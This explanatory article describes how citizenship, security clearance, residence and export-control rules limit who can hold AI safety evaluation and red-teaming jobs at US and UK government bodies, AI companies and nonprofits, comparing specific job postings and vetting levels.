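# Citizenship, security clearance and export-control limits on who can hold AI safety roles

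## Safety roles and the rules that limit who may hold them

People in AI safety roles evaluate, red-team (attack to find weaknesses), secure or align advanced AI systems. They work in government bodies, AI companies and nonprofits. Many of these jobs give access to something a foreign state would want, such as an unreleased model or classified intelligence about hackers, so governments and employers limit who may hold them. The limits can depend on citizenship, immigration status, how long a person has lived in the country, or a background investigation. Officials wrote most of the underlying rules before the AI industry existed, to protect government secrets and control exports of sensitive technology.

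Suppose a Chinese citizen with a new machine-learning doctorate from a US university wants to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The graduate has a work visa but no green card (US permanent residence). Three employers in the San Francisco Bay Area do this work. One is CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which tests companies' most capable models before release. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which requires US citizenship for employment there, according to *Careers at CAISSI*, so the graduate is ineligible.

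OpenAI's Preparedness team measures, among other things, whether the company's models could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. For one job on the team, *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, OpenAI accepted only "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, and people with asylum or refugee status. It cited export law, since the job may involve controlled technical data. The job was open in March 2026, when Cyber Daily reported on it in *5 years of experience required* (2026). The Chinese citizen would be ineligible for this job too, but would meet the requirement with a green card.

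The third employer, METR, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. When METR (2026) advertised for an engineer to run its evaluation infrastructure, it set no citizenship requirement and told applicants it could probably sponsor an H-1B, the visa for skilled workers, outside the annual cap. The hiring steps listed in METR's *Careers* are code screens, work tests and a trial of about two days.

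The type of employer does not determine whether a post is restricted, though. OpenAI advertised two other Preparedness posts, *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* and *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, without a US-person condition. In July 2026, Anthropic sought a biologist to run much the same kind of capability tests as OpenAI's restricted post. *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026) offered visa sponsorship and mentioned no US-person condition. Perhaps the two companies read export law differently, or perhaps Anthropic hires first and restricts access afterwards. Either way, the lack of a condition in an advertisement is weak evidence that access on the job is unrestricted. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), whatever the advertisement says, and nonprofits are not exempt merely for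 being nonprofits.

### What the work touches

The access a job gives is a better guide to its sensitivity than the employer's name. Some safety researchers work only with published papers, public benchmarks and models that anyone can download, so screening them protects very little. CAISSI's citizenship rule nevertheless covers both the staff who draft voluntary guidelines for industry and those who run its cyber evaluations, because the rule depends on the employer rather than the task.

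Unreleased models are more sensitive because they are typically more capable than a lab's public versions and have fewer restraints, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains. In most industries a company can protect technical secrets by controlling who opens which file. That may not be enough for a model, because an employee with permission to query it can get it to produce technical information that nobody at the company had written down. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log prompts and outputs as well as file access. A rival can also train an imitation on a model's outputs, so *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for labs that expect attacks by the most capable states, counts outputs among the assets to protect.

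Dangerous-capability results are the records of tests for whether a model can help with tasks such as making a pathogen or breaking into a network. These tests can themselves create a hazard. To learn whether a model can supply a missing step in making a weapon, a tester has to try to get that step from it, and if the test succeeds, the tester has the step too. According to Lawfare, a national-security law site, an American company therefore risks breaking export law even if it runs such a test in good faith and entirely inside the United States.

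Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer being able to refuse a request or close an account. RAND, a US policy research organization, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that theft would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" them. Few safety staff need to move weights, but more work close to them than one might expect. The main example is interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations. Thiergart and colleagues place interpretability work, along with training and fine-tuning, inside the isolated "weight enclaves" they propose for the most sensitive models.

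A government, not a lab, sets the terms of access to classified threat information. A tester may need this information to judge whether a model's attack resembles those carried out by hostile intelligence services. Disclosing it can reveal how the government learned of such attacks, and can get people killed. One job can combine several kinds of access. For example, a government cyber evaluator may query an unreleased model, record which systems it can break into, and compare the results with intelligence reports.

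### Citizenship, residence and vetting

Employers and governments use several easily confused tests to decide who gets this access. Citizenship is the bluntest, because it depends only on whether a person holds the required nationality, regardless of their conduct.

Permanent residence matters mainly in US export law, which counts both citizens and permanent residents as US persons. A Chinese citizen with a green card is still a foreign national, because they are not a US citizen, but export law does not class them as a "foreign person", a term that excludes permanent residents and refugees. CAISSI would reject this candidate, while OpenAI's biological-risk team would consider the application.

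Years of residence measure how much of a person's life investigators can check. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that also tests advanced models, can hire almost all nationalities into technical roles, according to AISI's *Careers*. Not all roles there need security vetting, but those that do usually require at least two recent years in the UK for the middle levels of vetting and at least ten for the highest. A British citizen who has spent the past decade in California may therefore fail a residence requirement that a foreigner who has spent it in London could meet.

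Vetting is any check of a person's background, contacts and finances by a government or an employer. A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a named person may see classified information up to a given level. A company cannot grant a clearance, but it can run its own checks. Thiergart and colleagues propose that a lab sort every position into five sensitivity levels by its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Staff at all five levels would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire that US clearance applicants complete. Staff at the third level and above would report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth and fifth would also give notice of travel and sit for interviews. The lab would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

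Even so, the draft calls private vetting "inherently limited" and leaves open whether any lab could do enough without government help. Private vetting falls short of government vetting because a company may use only records that a private party can lawfully obtain. British vetting officers check the files of the Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency. US officials can require a cleared employee to consent in advance to searches of bank, credit and foreign-travel records, which can be carried out if signs of a leak or unexplained wealth turn up later.

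### How a clearance works

For a clearance, investigators collect facts about the applicant, and an adjudicator then decides whether those facts justify access. In 1994 Congress told the president to require both steps across the executive branch, in a provision now in the U.S. Code, and *Executive Order 12968* (1995), in the Federal Register, set the standards. Adjudicators look for loyalty, honesty, discretion and sound judgment, and for freedom from "conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". They must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, which in practice means against the applicant, so a person can be refused without having done anything wrong. Those who are approved must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and show a need to know the particular information before they can see it.

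The usual US clearance levels in AI work are Secret and Top Secret. TS/SCI is a Top Secret clearance with added access to "sensitive compartmented information", meaning intelligence that agencies keep in separate compartments. Anthropic has named all three as useful in a job posting for staff who guide its products through government security approval.

In Britain, according to the government's guide *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2024), the employer must first confirm that the role needs a clearance. The candidate then completes a questionnaire, and officials check the answers against criminal, credit and security records. At the highest level, an officer also interviews the candidate, usually for about three hours, about family, money, drugs, travel and general political views. The purpose is to find out whether anyone could bribe or blackmail the candidate. The levels below come from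 the companion guide, *National security vetting* (2024). The first is not formally a clearance, and the employer runs it.

| UK level | Typical access | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | OFFICIAL material; all civil servants need it | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Sites, people or material at risk from terrorists | BPSS, questionnaire, full criminal record, Security Service records |
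| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | As for CTC, plus credit and financial history |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET | As for SC, plus a full review of finances and interviews with the candidate and referees |

A US security clearance requires citizenship, but citizens do not receive one automatically. NIST (2025) required applicants for an AI research scientist post at CAISI to be citizens. For a cyber post there, it also required a current TS/SCI clearance, explaining that the work needs immediate access to classified intelligence. The clearance requirement excludes most Americans too. Agencies may seek a clearance only for someone with a demonstrated need for access, so a citizen who has never done cleared work cannot get one before applying.

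There is a narrow exception for non-citizens, usually called a Limited Access Authorization (ClearanceJobs, *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*). Under Executive Order 12968, an agency with compelling reasons may let a foreign national with special expertise see classified information for a specific project, provided investigators can cover the last ten years of the person's life. The person may see only information that the United States would release to their own country. That limit is presumably very low for a citizen of China, though an agency head can make exceptions.

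The order also separates eligibility for classified access from suitability for a government job, so a rule against employing non-citizens even on unclassified work needs some basis other than the clearance system. When a US agency refuses someone a clearance, that person can normally get written reasons and appeal to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. A citizenship rule excludes people without any individual finding for them to contest.

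### What screening buys and what it costs

The case for screening starts with the fact that a thief can get into an AI company through its people, without hacking anything. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribes, extortion and "candidate placement", which means getting one's own agent hired. Technical defenses are weaker against someone who already has authorized access. A check before hiring may turn up heavy debts, undisclosed contacts with a foreign government, or a parent whom that government could threaten. In the last case, screening also spares the applicant from becoming a target. Nevo adds that companies bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their systems, so they will spend too little on security if left alone. This gives governments a reason to take an interest in who works there.

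A citizenship test probably makes it harder for a foreign government to place an agent in a safety role, and it excludes some people whom that government could influence through their families. But it doesn't exclude native-born citizens whose gambling debts leave them open to bribery, or naturalized citizens who still have relatives abroad. Investigators can look for these weaknesses directly by vetting each candidate, but this is slower, more intrusive and more expensive. A nationality rule is much easier for a government to apply quickly and uniformly.

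These rules narrow an already small pool of candidates. NIST advertised the TS/SCI cyber post under a special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", but limited it to people who already held that clearance, one of the hardest to get. Citizenship rules exclude a larger share of candidates in AI than in most fields. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, though this overstates the share excluded because some of them are now citizens. Those excluded will still work somewhere, and some may go to China, which Just Security regards as the main alternative destination.

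Nobody can count the thefts that screening has prevented, or the flaws that excluded researchers would have found in a model, so comparing them requires judgment about particular kinds of access. The argument for strict screening is strong for access to model weights. A lab cannot take back a stolen copy, and few people need the power to move weights, so even severe checks exclude few candidates. There is almost no argument for strict screening for published research. The main dispute is over evaluators and red-teamers, whose access falls between these two. They query unreleased models and try to get dangerous answers from them. Just Security recommends that labs review these employees' foreign contacts and decide case by case, except where export law requires a license or prohibits access. A flat nationality rule would turn away many people who could pass that review.

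## The US government tester that employs only citizens

CAISSI tests AI models for the US government, mainly for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers submit their models voluntarily, and CAISSI cannot block a launch. It also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and looks for backdoors in them. Six small teams in Washington and San Francisco do this work. Their budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK AISI receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

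The body has had three names. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, adjusted its priorities and made it industry's main government contact for testing. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a change of emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". The body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, to reflect an executive order in which President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply with the same order.

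NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center, now under its third name, largely the same mandate it had in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Two provisions are relevant to hiring. CAISSI is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, and to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, whose own work is mostly classified.

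### Where the citizenship requirement comes from

CAISI's rule comes from the wider federal civil service. Most federal civilian jobs belong to the "competitive service", which agencies fill by open competition under civil-service law, and as a rule only citizens and US nationals may hold them. (Nationals who are not citizens are mostly people born in American Samoa.) The rule covers every kind of work, secret or not. It nearly disappeared in June 1976, when the Supreme Court decided *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, a suit by five Chinese permanent residents of San Francisco, one of whom had applied to be a janitor. The Civil Service Commission had defended its ban on non-citizens partly by arguing that one blanket rule was simpler than working out which posts were sensitive. The Court did not think that convenience could justify shutting lawful residents out of the whole federal service. It left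 open whether broader national interests could, such as encouraging immigrants to naturalize, but held that the president or Congress would have to make that decision. Three months later, President Ford imposed the ban through Executive Order 11935, which is still the basis of the rule.

An agency may, however, appoint a non-citizen when no qualified citizen is available, although the appointment is then "excepted" and does not carry the rights to move between federal posts that a citizen would earn. Congress's annual spending laws also generally forbid agencies to pay non-citizens working in the continental United States, except permanent residents who are seeking citizenship and some refugees. The spending laws would therefore rule out the Chinese graduate with a work visa even if CAISI could find no qualified American. A colleague with a green card who was seeking citizenship might be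 eligible under both rules, but NIST states flatly that employment requires citizenship, so such a person would have no reason to apply.

NIST has recruited for CAISI under "direct-hire authority", which agencies can use where candidates are scarce. It speeds up hiring by removing the usual steps for choosing among applicants. NIST said in its cyber notice that it would not rate and rank candidates or give preference to military veterans. Jobs filled this way remain in the competitive service, so the citizenship rule still applies. For example, NIST listed a different job, which needed no clearance, as competitive service in a direct-hire notice published in May 2026.

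### Which posts also require a clearance

CAISI's notices from 2025 and 2026 differ much more on clearances than on citizenship.

| Post | Advertised | Main work | Clearance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research Scientist | December 2025 | Methods for measuring AI systems in real use | None mentioned |
| AI Evaluations Scientist, Biological AI Models | February 2026 | Testing specialized models, such as biomolecular design tools | None mentioned |
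| Senior Cyber Offense Specialist | February 2026 | Comparing AI hacking abilities with real attackers' methods | Current TS/SCI |
| Biologist, lead for chemical-biological evaluations of language models | May 2026 | Designing tests and representing CAISI among other agencies | Current TS/SCI |
| Agent Security researchers and engineers | Undated | Red-teaming AI agents | None mentioned |
| Frontier Assessment technical staff | Undated | Assessing US and foreign models | None mentioned |

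NIST required a clearance for one of its two biology posts but not the other, so the subject alone doesn't decide whether a post needs one. The *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* would share findings with other agencies and sit on their working groups. Besides citizenship, NIST required a current TS/SCI clearance for this post, for the same reason as in its cyber notice. The other biologist would also analyze what a model's abilities meant for national security, but NIST asked for no clearance. The copy of that notice on the jobs site Jobright, *AI Evaluations Scientist, Biological AI Models*, is tagged "U.S. Citizen Only".

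Similarly, the cyber specialist in NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026) would match AI capabilities to the tactics of real adversaries, which is hard to do without intelligence reports. NIST's Agent Security staff would also attack AI systems, but they would publish research and guidelines about what they found, and NIST mentioned no clearance for them. It also mentioned none for Frontier Assessment, although that team tracks threats to national security and briefs officials. *Apply on USAJobs*, NIST's notice for the research scientist, described research papers and public workshops. NIST seems to require clearance for jobs that involve contact with the intelligence agencies. However, a person hired through a notice that does not require clearance may still need it later.

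Getting a TS/SCI clearance is slow. In 2024 and 2025 the average Top Secret case took roughly eight months, according to government figures that exclude the slowest tenth. For the Top Secret part, investigators interview the applicant and people who know them, and check addresses, jobs, finances, foreign travel and foreign contacts, going back ten years in most respects. Access to compartmented intelligence requires a separate decision under the intelligence agencies' own standards, and some agencies add a polygraph. An official must then "read in" the holder to each compartment the work requires. Relatives abroad or long stays overseas can add to the time, so a naturalized citizen may wait longer than one born in the United States.

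Many federal job notices require only that a candidate be "able to obtain" a clearance. The agency then chooses the person it wants, sponsors the investigation and waits for the result. NIST required a "current" clearance, which limited its choice to people whom another agency or contractor had already sponsored. It also made the clearance a "selective placement factor", meaning that an applicant without one is unqualified, regardless of scientific ability. People who once had a clearance may not qualify either, because anyone out of cleared work for more than two years generally has to start the process again.

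Very few people can have met both the clearance and the experience requirements for the chemical-biological lead. More than a million Americans hold a Top Secret clearance, but the lead also needed at least a year's experience, at a mid-career federal grade or the equivalent, of applying biology or a related science to security evaluations of AI systems. For the higher of two pay bands, the candidate had to have led such evaluations independently. This kind of work has existed for only a few years, and much of it takes place in companies and nonprofits, where a biologist rarely needs a clearance. NIST presumably judged that a lead who could not read the relevant intelligence for eight months would be of little use, because models change faster than that. If it had accepted candidates who were able to obtain a clearance but did not yet hold one, the lead could have started on unclassified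 evaluations, which are CAISI's actual mandate.

### A "severe shortage of candidates"

The "severe shortage" in NIST's cyber notice is standard wording that also appears in its other direct-hire notices for CAISI. NIST used it in 2024 to recruit a biosecurity lead for the US AI Safety Institute (*Biologist Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)*) and again in April 2026 to recruit someone to oversee laboratory safety (*Division Safety Representative Job in Gaithersburg, MD*, 2026). The second job was open to citizens, nationals and "those who owe allegiance to the U.S." The wording is evidence that NIST finds technical staff hard to recruit in general, but only weak evidence of a shortage of AI testers in particular.

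By law, direct hire requires a shortage of candidates, but hiring a non-citizen requires that no qualified citizen be available, which is much harder to show. An agency can therefore declare a severe shortage and still reject every foreign applicant without contradicting itself.

NIST explains why it requires clearances but not why it requires citizenship, and the federal rule means it doesn't have to. CAISI's duties still support a reasonable case for requiring citizenship. Companies hand over unreleased models voluntarily and could stop if one leaked. CAISI also assesses the AI systems of "adversary" countries and is supposed to protect American technology from foreign regulation, so a citizen of one of the countries concerned could face a conflict of loyalties. And because citizens are at least eligible for a clearance if an unclassified project becomes classified, managers can move staff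 around freely. These arguments are strongest for the cyber and chemical-biological teams and weak for someone on the Applied Systems team who checks whether a public benchmark is statistically valid. The UK AISI has similar duties but no such blanket rule.

The citizenship rule may not be what limits CAISSI's size at present. With $10 million and no permanent director, the center could not take on many more researchers of any nationality. According to NIST, none of its six teams was hiring by September 30, 2026. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move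 to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research, although in late November it released draft guidance for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### What remains open to non-citizens

The citizenship rule applies to employees, but some people who work with CAISI are not employees. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed three ways for experts to take part: federal employment, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits.

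CAISI's Applied Systems team also takes part in the NRC Research Associateship Program, through which the National Academies place researchers in federal laboratories. Some agencies in the program accept foreign postdocs, but NIST requires its associates to be US citizens.

Guest researchers are the exception. They belong to a much larger group that NIST calls associates, who work in its laboratories but are not on its staff. To become one, a foreign scientist contacts the NIST researcher they want to work with, and NIST helps those it accepts get a J-1 exchange visitor visa. NIST has about 2,800 employees and 3,200 associates at its Maryland headquarters, and 560 employees and 940 associates in Boulder, Colorado, according to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). NIST researchers estimated that several hundred of these people were not US citizens.

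Early in 2026 NIST came close to removing many of its foreign researchers. Supervisors began telling them they could stay no more than three years, counting time already served. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) first reported that graduate students and postdocs would get two-year agreements with a possible third year, and that NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve every agreement personally. A doctorate usually takes five years or more, so the limit would have ended many students' projects midway. Reviews were to begin in March with people from "high-risk" countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and to reach Britons, Canadians, Australians and New Zealanders by the end of the year. NIST scientists told Physics Today that they understood the limit to cover green-card holders too, which would have made it broader than the "foreign person" category in export law.

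NIST put none of this in writing for its staff. On February 17 it told journalists that it was still developing the criteria, which it said would ensure that the associate program served NIST's mission while "minimizing risk to the nation". Sources inside NIST told Boulder Reporting Lab that managers were already applying them. The criteria built on *Safeguarding International Science*, a research-security framework that Strouse, Wood and colleagues (2025) had revised in November. The revision came with a risk matrix that treats affiliations with universities or military bodies in seven countries, including China, as high-risk indicators. Such a test is narrower than a limit on everyone from a given country, because it depends on what a person has done.

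House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected in a letter to Burkhardt that the policy would also hurt American companies, which send their own researchers to NIST and depend on foreign talent in emerging fields. Congress had itself pressed for tighter research security at NIST. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed the Commerce Department to review it, as MeriTalk noted. On March 6, Burkhardt wrote to staff that there was "no explicit ban on foreign national research associates from any country" and no cap on their time at NIST. He added that NIST was still reviewing its security rules. According to Boulder Reporting Lab, managers stopped shortening agreements but did not restore those they had already cut, and some foreign researchers were leaving anyway. Most of the people who described these events worked in physics, and it is unclear whether any were CAISI's guests.

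NIST's security had a gap that a limit on foreigners would not have closed. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that NIST asked foreign associates to disclose their employers, other appointments, research funding and any part in foreign talent-recruitment programs. It asked American associates only about their employers and affiliations. An American with an undisclosed grant from a Chinese university could therefore pass unnoticed, and GAO concluded that NIST was missing chances to assess such risks. Asking everyone the same questions would do less harm than losing several hundred researchers. The White House has since moved some way in this direction. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reports that the administration's August 2026 science strategy combines new safeguards for research with a promise to attract "top-tier global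 talent" in fields critical to national security. The previous year's National Security Strategy had said that global talent "undercuts American workers".

A nonprofit may be the safer choice for a non-citizen who wants to do this kind of testing. CAISI can make voluntary agreements with private evaluators as well as developers, and the evaluators' staff do not become federal employees. METR, for instance, could assign a foreign engineer to a joint project without NIST hiring or hosting anyone. CAISI would still decide what to share with METR, and the engineer could not see the classified intelligence that CAISI's cyber and chemical-biological leads use.

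## The UK AI Security Institute: open to most nationalities, vetted by residence

CAISI employs only US citizens, but its British counterpart, AISI, also employs foreigners. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and so of the civil service. It can hire people of almost any nationality into technical posts, mainly as researchers and engineers, and can sponsor their visas. Applicants for non-technical posts, such as those in policy and operations, must meet the civil service's nationality rules. The Chinese graduate whom CAISI would turn away could therefore test unreleased models for the British government soon after arriving in London, though only in some teams.

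### The civil service nationality rules

British law generally forbids the civil service to employ "aliens", a ban dating from the Act of Settlement of 1700. The Cabinet Office's *Annex A*, which sets out the current rules, defines an alien as anyone who is not a British, Commonwealth or Irish citizen or a "British protected person", a rare status left over from the empire. The Commonwealth has 56 member states, most of them former British colonies, so an Indian, Nigerian or Pakistani citizen with the right to work in Britain can apply for most civil service jobs. Americans count as aliens, just as Chinese citizens do, even though the United States is a British ally.

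Since Brexit, EU citizens have qualified mainly through the EU Settlement Scheme, which was for people living in Britain by the end of 2020. A German who moves to London now also counts as an alien. Someone with two nationalities needs only one that qualifies.

Permanent residence may not be enough to qualify for a non-technical post at AISI. AISI lists "indefinite leave to remain", the British equivalent of a green card, as one way to qualify. But the Cabinet Office accepts it only from people who could have used the EU scheme, and AISI repeated that condition on the application form for one of its own jobs. A Chinese or American citizen with indefinite leave should ask before relying on it.

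According to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment*, about 75 percent of civil service posts are open to Commonwealth and European citizens, and the rest are "reserved" for UK nationals because they require special allegiance to the state. All jobs in the three intelligence agencies are reserved. Elsewhere, a minister may reserve a post only if the work falls into certain categories, such as access to intelligence from those agencies, and the minister judges that a UK national must hold it. The Equality Act 2010, Britain's main discrimination law, expressly allows the civil service to restrict jobs by nationality.

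### Why technical posts can depart from the rules

AISI does not state which legal route it uses to hire aliens into technical posts. It probably uses an "aliens' certificate", which a department can issue with the consent of the Minister for the Civil Service, who is the prime minister. To issue one for a named person, the department must show either that no suitably qualified UK national is available or that the candidate has "exceptional qualifications or experience". The certificate lasts five years, and the department can renew it if the conditions still apply. Because the appointment depends on the certificate, a researcher hired this way has less job security than a British colleague.

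The second ground makes the British rule workable for a field like AI, because it lets a department hire an exceptional foreigner even when qualified Britons have applied. A US agency cannot do this. A British department can also get a certificate for a whole class of jobs, but then it must show a shortage of UK nationals.

Some people work at AISI on secondment from other employers or on consulting contracts. The nationality rules may not apply to them, because those rules govern civil service appointments.

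AISI has also obtained an exemption from the separate rule that civil servants must be hired through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission let AISI appoint a small number of specialists for fixed periods without open competition, provided that they passed several technical and behavioural interviews and that AISI reported on how it used the exemption. It later raised the number. The exemption does not lift the ban on aliens, but AISI's argument for it, that the government lacked people with these skills, is close to the argument a department would make for an aliens' certificate.

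### What each level of vetting requires

Everyone AISI chooses needs the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a basic check that the employer runs itself. It covers only the last three years of a person's employment history. Anyone who spent six months or more of that period abroad must account for the time, and may have to provide a police certificate from the country concerned. The *Baseline Personnel Security Standard BPSS Policy* (2024) allows a department to "risk-manage and onboard" a person with limited UK residency, which is how a newcomer to the UK can start work.

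The levels above it are the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) for SECRET material and Developed Vetting (DV) for TOP SECRET. At all three, officials search police and Security Service (MI5) records for the candidate. Depending on the level, they may also look up the candidate's partner, recent former partners, parents and housemates.

These checks depend on existing records, so each level above the BPSS usually requires a minimum period of UK residence. AISI has given several different figures. Its careers page lists ten years or more for DV, but *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a job notice that closed in March 2026, listed around five. The table compares AISI's figures with those of Avon and Somerset Police, a force in the west of England that refuses clearance to anyone below its minimums.

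| Level | AISI careers page | AISI job notices | Avon and Somerset Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| CTC | 2 years or more | No figure | 3 years |
| SC | 2 years or more | 2 years or 5 years | 5 years |
| DV | 10 years or more | About 5 years or about 10 years | 10 years |

The UK sets no fixed number of years of residence for DV, so neither of AISI's figures is a national rule. *National security vetting*, from UK Security Vetting (the government's main vetting body), gives no number of years for any clearance level and refers readers to the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) for details. Under that document, a candidate must have lived in Britain long enough for the checks to produce the required assurance, which "may range from 3 to 10 years" depending on the level, but a lack of residence is "not necessarily a bar". The department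 that needs the clearance sets the level for the post and usually makes the decision, though it may leave that to UK Security Vetting.

In practice, departments normally expect ten years' UK residence for DV, though some will consider as few as about five. The British Army's *What are the residency requirements for intelligence operator* gives ten years for its Intelligence Corps. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, which invites scientists to register for future jobs on the chemical and biological team, gives a minimum of five of the last ten years, including at least twelve months in a row. The two figures may differ because investigators look back over ten years but need the person to have been in Britain for only about half of that time. A candidate with six years' residence can go by the notice for the particular job, and ask if it is unclear.

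AISI asks for two years of UK residence for SC clearance, which is below the Cabinet Office's range. This suggests AISI is willing to take more risk than most departments to hire the people it wants, at least outside its chemical and biological team.

### Which teams require clearance

| Team or post | Clearance | UK residence | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and Autonomous Systems | BPSS; eligibility for CTC strongly preferred | None stated | Any may apply |
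| Agentic AI Risk | Eligibility for SC preferred; DV possible | 2 years for SC, about 5 for DV | Any may apply |
| Strategic Awareness | SC required; DV possible | At least 2 years for SC | None stated |
| Chem-Bio, expression of interest | DV required | 5 of the last 10 years | Any may apply |
| Chem-Bio, research scientist | SC and DV required | 5 years for SC, about 10 for DV | Any may apply |
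| Chem-Bio, engineering lead | SC required; DV possible | 5 years for SC, about 10 for DV | UK nationals only |

The cyber team's vetting requirement is surprisingly light. Its staff test whether AI models can break into networks, work with the government's National Cyber Security Centre, and had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* requires only the BPSS, with a strong preference for people who could get a CTC, and a foreigner who has just arrived in London can apply. NIST's cyber specialist needed a current TS/SCI clearance, which ruled out most Americans, though that job probably relied more on intelligence reports.

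This openness is risky because the BPSS would probably miss a competent foreign agent with a genuine career. It includes no check of MI5's records and covers only three years of employment. AISI seems to accept that risk for people who query unreleased models and to reserve deeper checks for those who handle government secrets.

The agent-risk team studies how AI agents could escape human control. AISI wants it to draw on expertise "only available within government", especially from the national security agencies, which would explain the preference for SC. The Strategic Awareness team forecasts AI progress and briefs senior officials. Much of its research uses published material, but *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a 2025 AISI job notice, made SC compulsory. AISI has also recruited for teams on model transparency and on how AI influences people. It said it might hire people of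 any nationality for both, and job-board copies of the 2026 notices mention no clearance, though they are incomplete.

The nationality rule is much stricter for chemical and biological work. The AI Security Institute reserved the post of *Engineering Lead- Chem Bio* for UK nationals, including dual nationals. The government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can evaluate national-security risks, because the work needs "access to very sensitive knowledge". This is especially true of chemical and biological weapons, where the details a tester needs to judge a model's answer may be secret, whereas good hackers can learn most of their skills from public sources. The job also includes building up the team's access to secure computers at several levels of classification.

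A research scientist on the same team needs DV but is not formally required to be a British citizen. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026, included AISI's standard statement that it may be able to hire any nationality, but job-board copies of reserved posts carry that statement too. AISI was more candid about a similar job in 2025. Its *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models* limited the post to people who could meet the criteria for DV, "which is largely restricted to UK nationals".

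British policy is more generous than NIST's in that departments should not expect applicants to hold a clearance already, except for short-term posts that they must fill urgently. AISI sponsors clearance for the people it chooses, so a university biologist who has never done classified work can apply for a Chem-Bio post. Security Cleared Jobs' *How long does it take to obtain security clearance in the UK?* gives about six weeks for SC and six to nine months for DV, too long for candidates who expect to start within a week. After assessing the risk, departments can make conditional appointments while vetting continues, but UK Security Vetting advises people not to leave their current job until their clearance has come through.

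### Three newcomers to London

Suppose three equally good machine-learning researchers arrive in London on the same day. One is a Chinese citizen who has always lived in Beijing, one is a Canadian from Toronto, and one is a British citizen who has spent the past fifteen years in California. All three stay in Britain and keep their nationalities. The table shows which posts each could apply for by the end of the first, third and tenth years if AISI's terms stayed the same.

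| By the end of | Chinese citizen | Canadian citizen | British citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | Cyber, agent risk, model transparency and human influence | The same, plus non-technical posts that need no clearance | As for the Canadian |
| Year three | Also Strategic Awareness, if granted SC | Also Strategic Awareness and non-technical posts that need SC, if granted it | As for the Canadian |
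| Year ten | Also Chem-Bio research on paper, but probably not in practice | Also Chem-Bio research, if granted DV | All posts, including reserved ones, if granted the clearance |

In the first year, the British citizen has little advantage over the Canadian. The British citizen may legally hold the reserved engineering job, but AISI expects five years' residence for it. The main difference is that the Canadian needs a visa. AISI offers sponsorship for technical posts, so a Canadian who wanted a policy job might need another route to the right to work, such as a youth mobility visa. All three would be at a disadvantage for the agent-risk team because none could yet get SC.

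By the end of the third year, all three have more than the two years of residence that AISI usually asks for at SC level, but less than the five for Chem-Bio. A Chinese citizen who applied for Strategic Awareness would meet the residence condition, but vetting officers would then decide whether the candidate's family or contacts in China left them open to pressure. The officers could refuse clearance. According to *SC*, UK Security Vetting's guide for applicants, they could also grant it with restrictions or schedule an early review of a particular risk. AISI could therefore employ someone on most of a team's work while keeping them away from, for example, intelligence about their own country.

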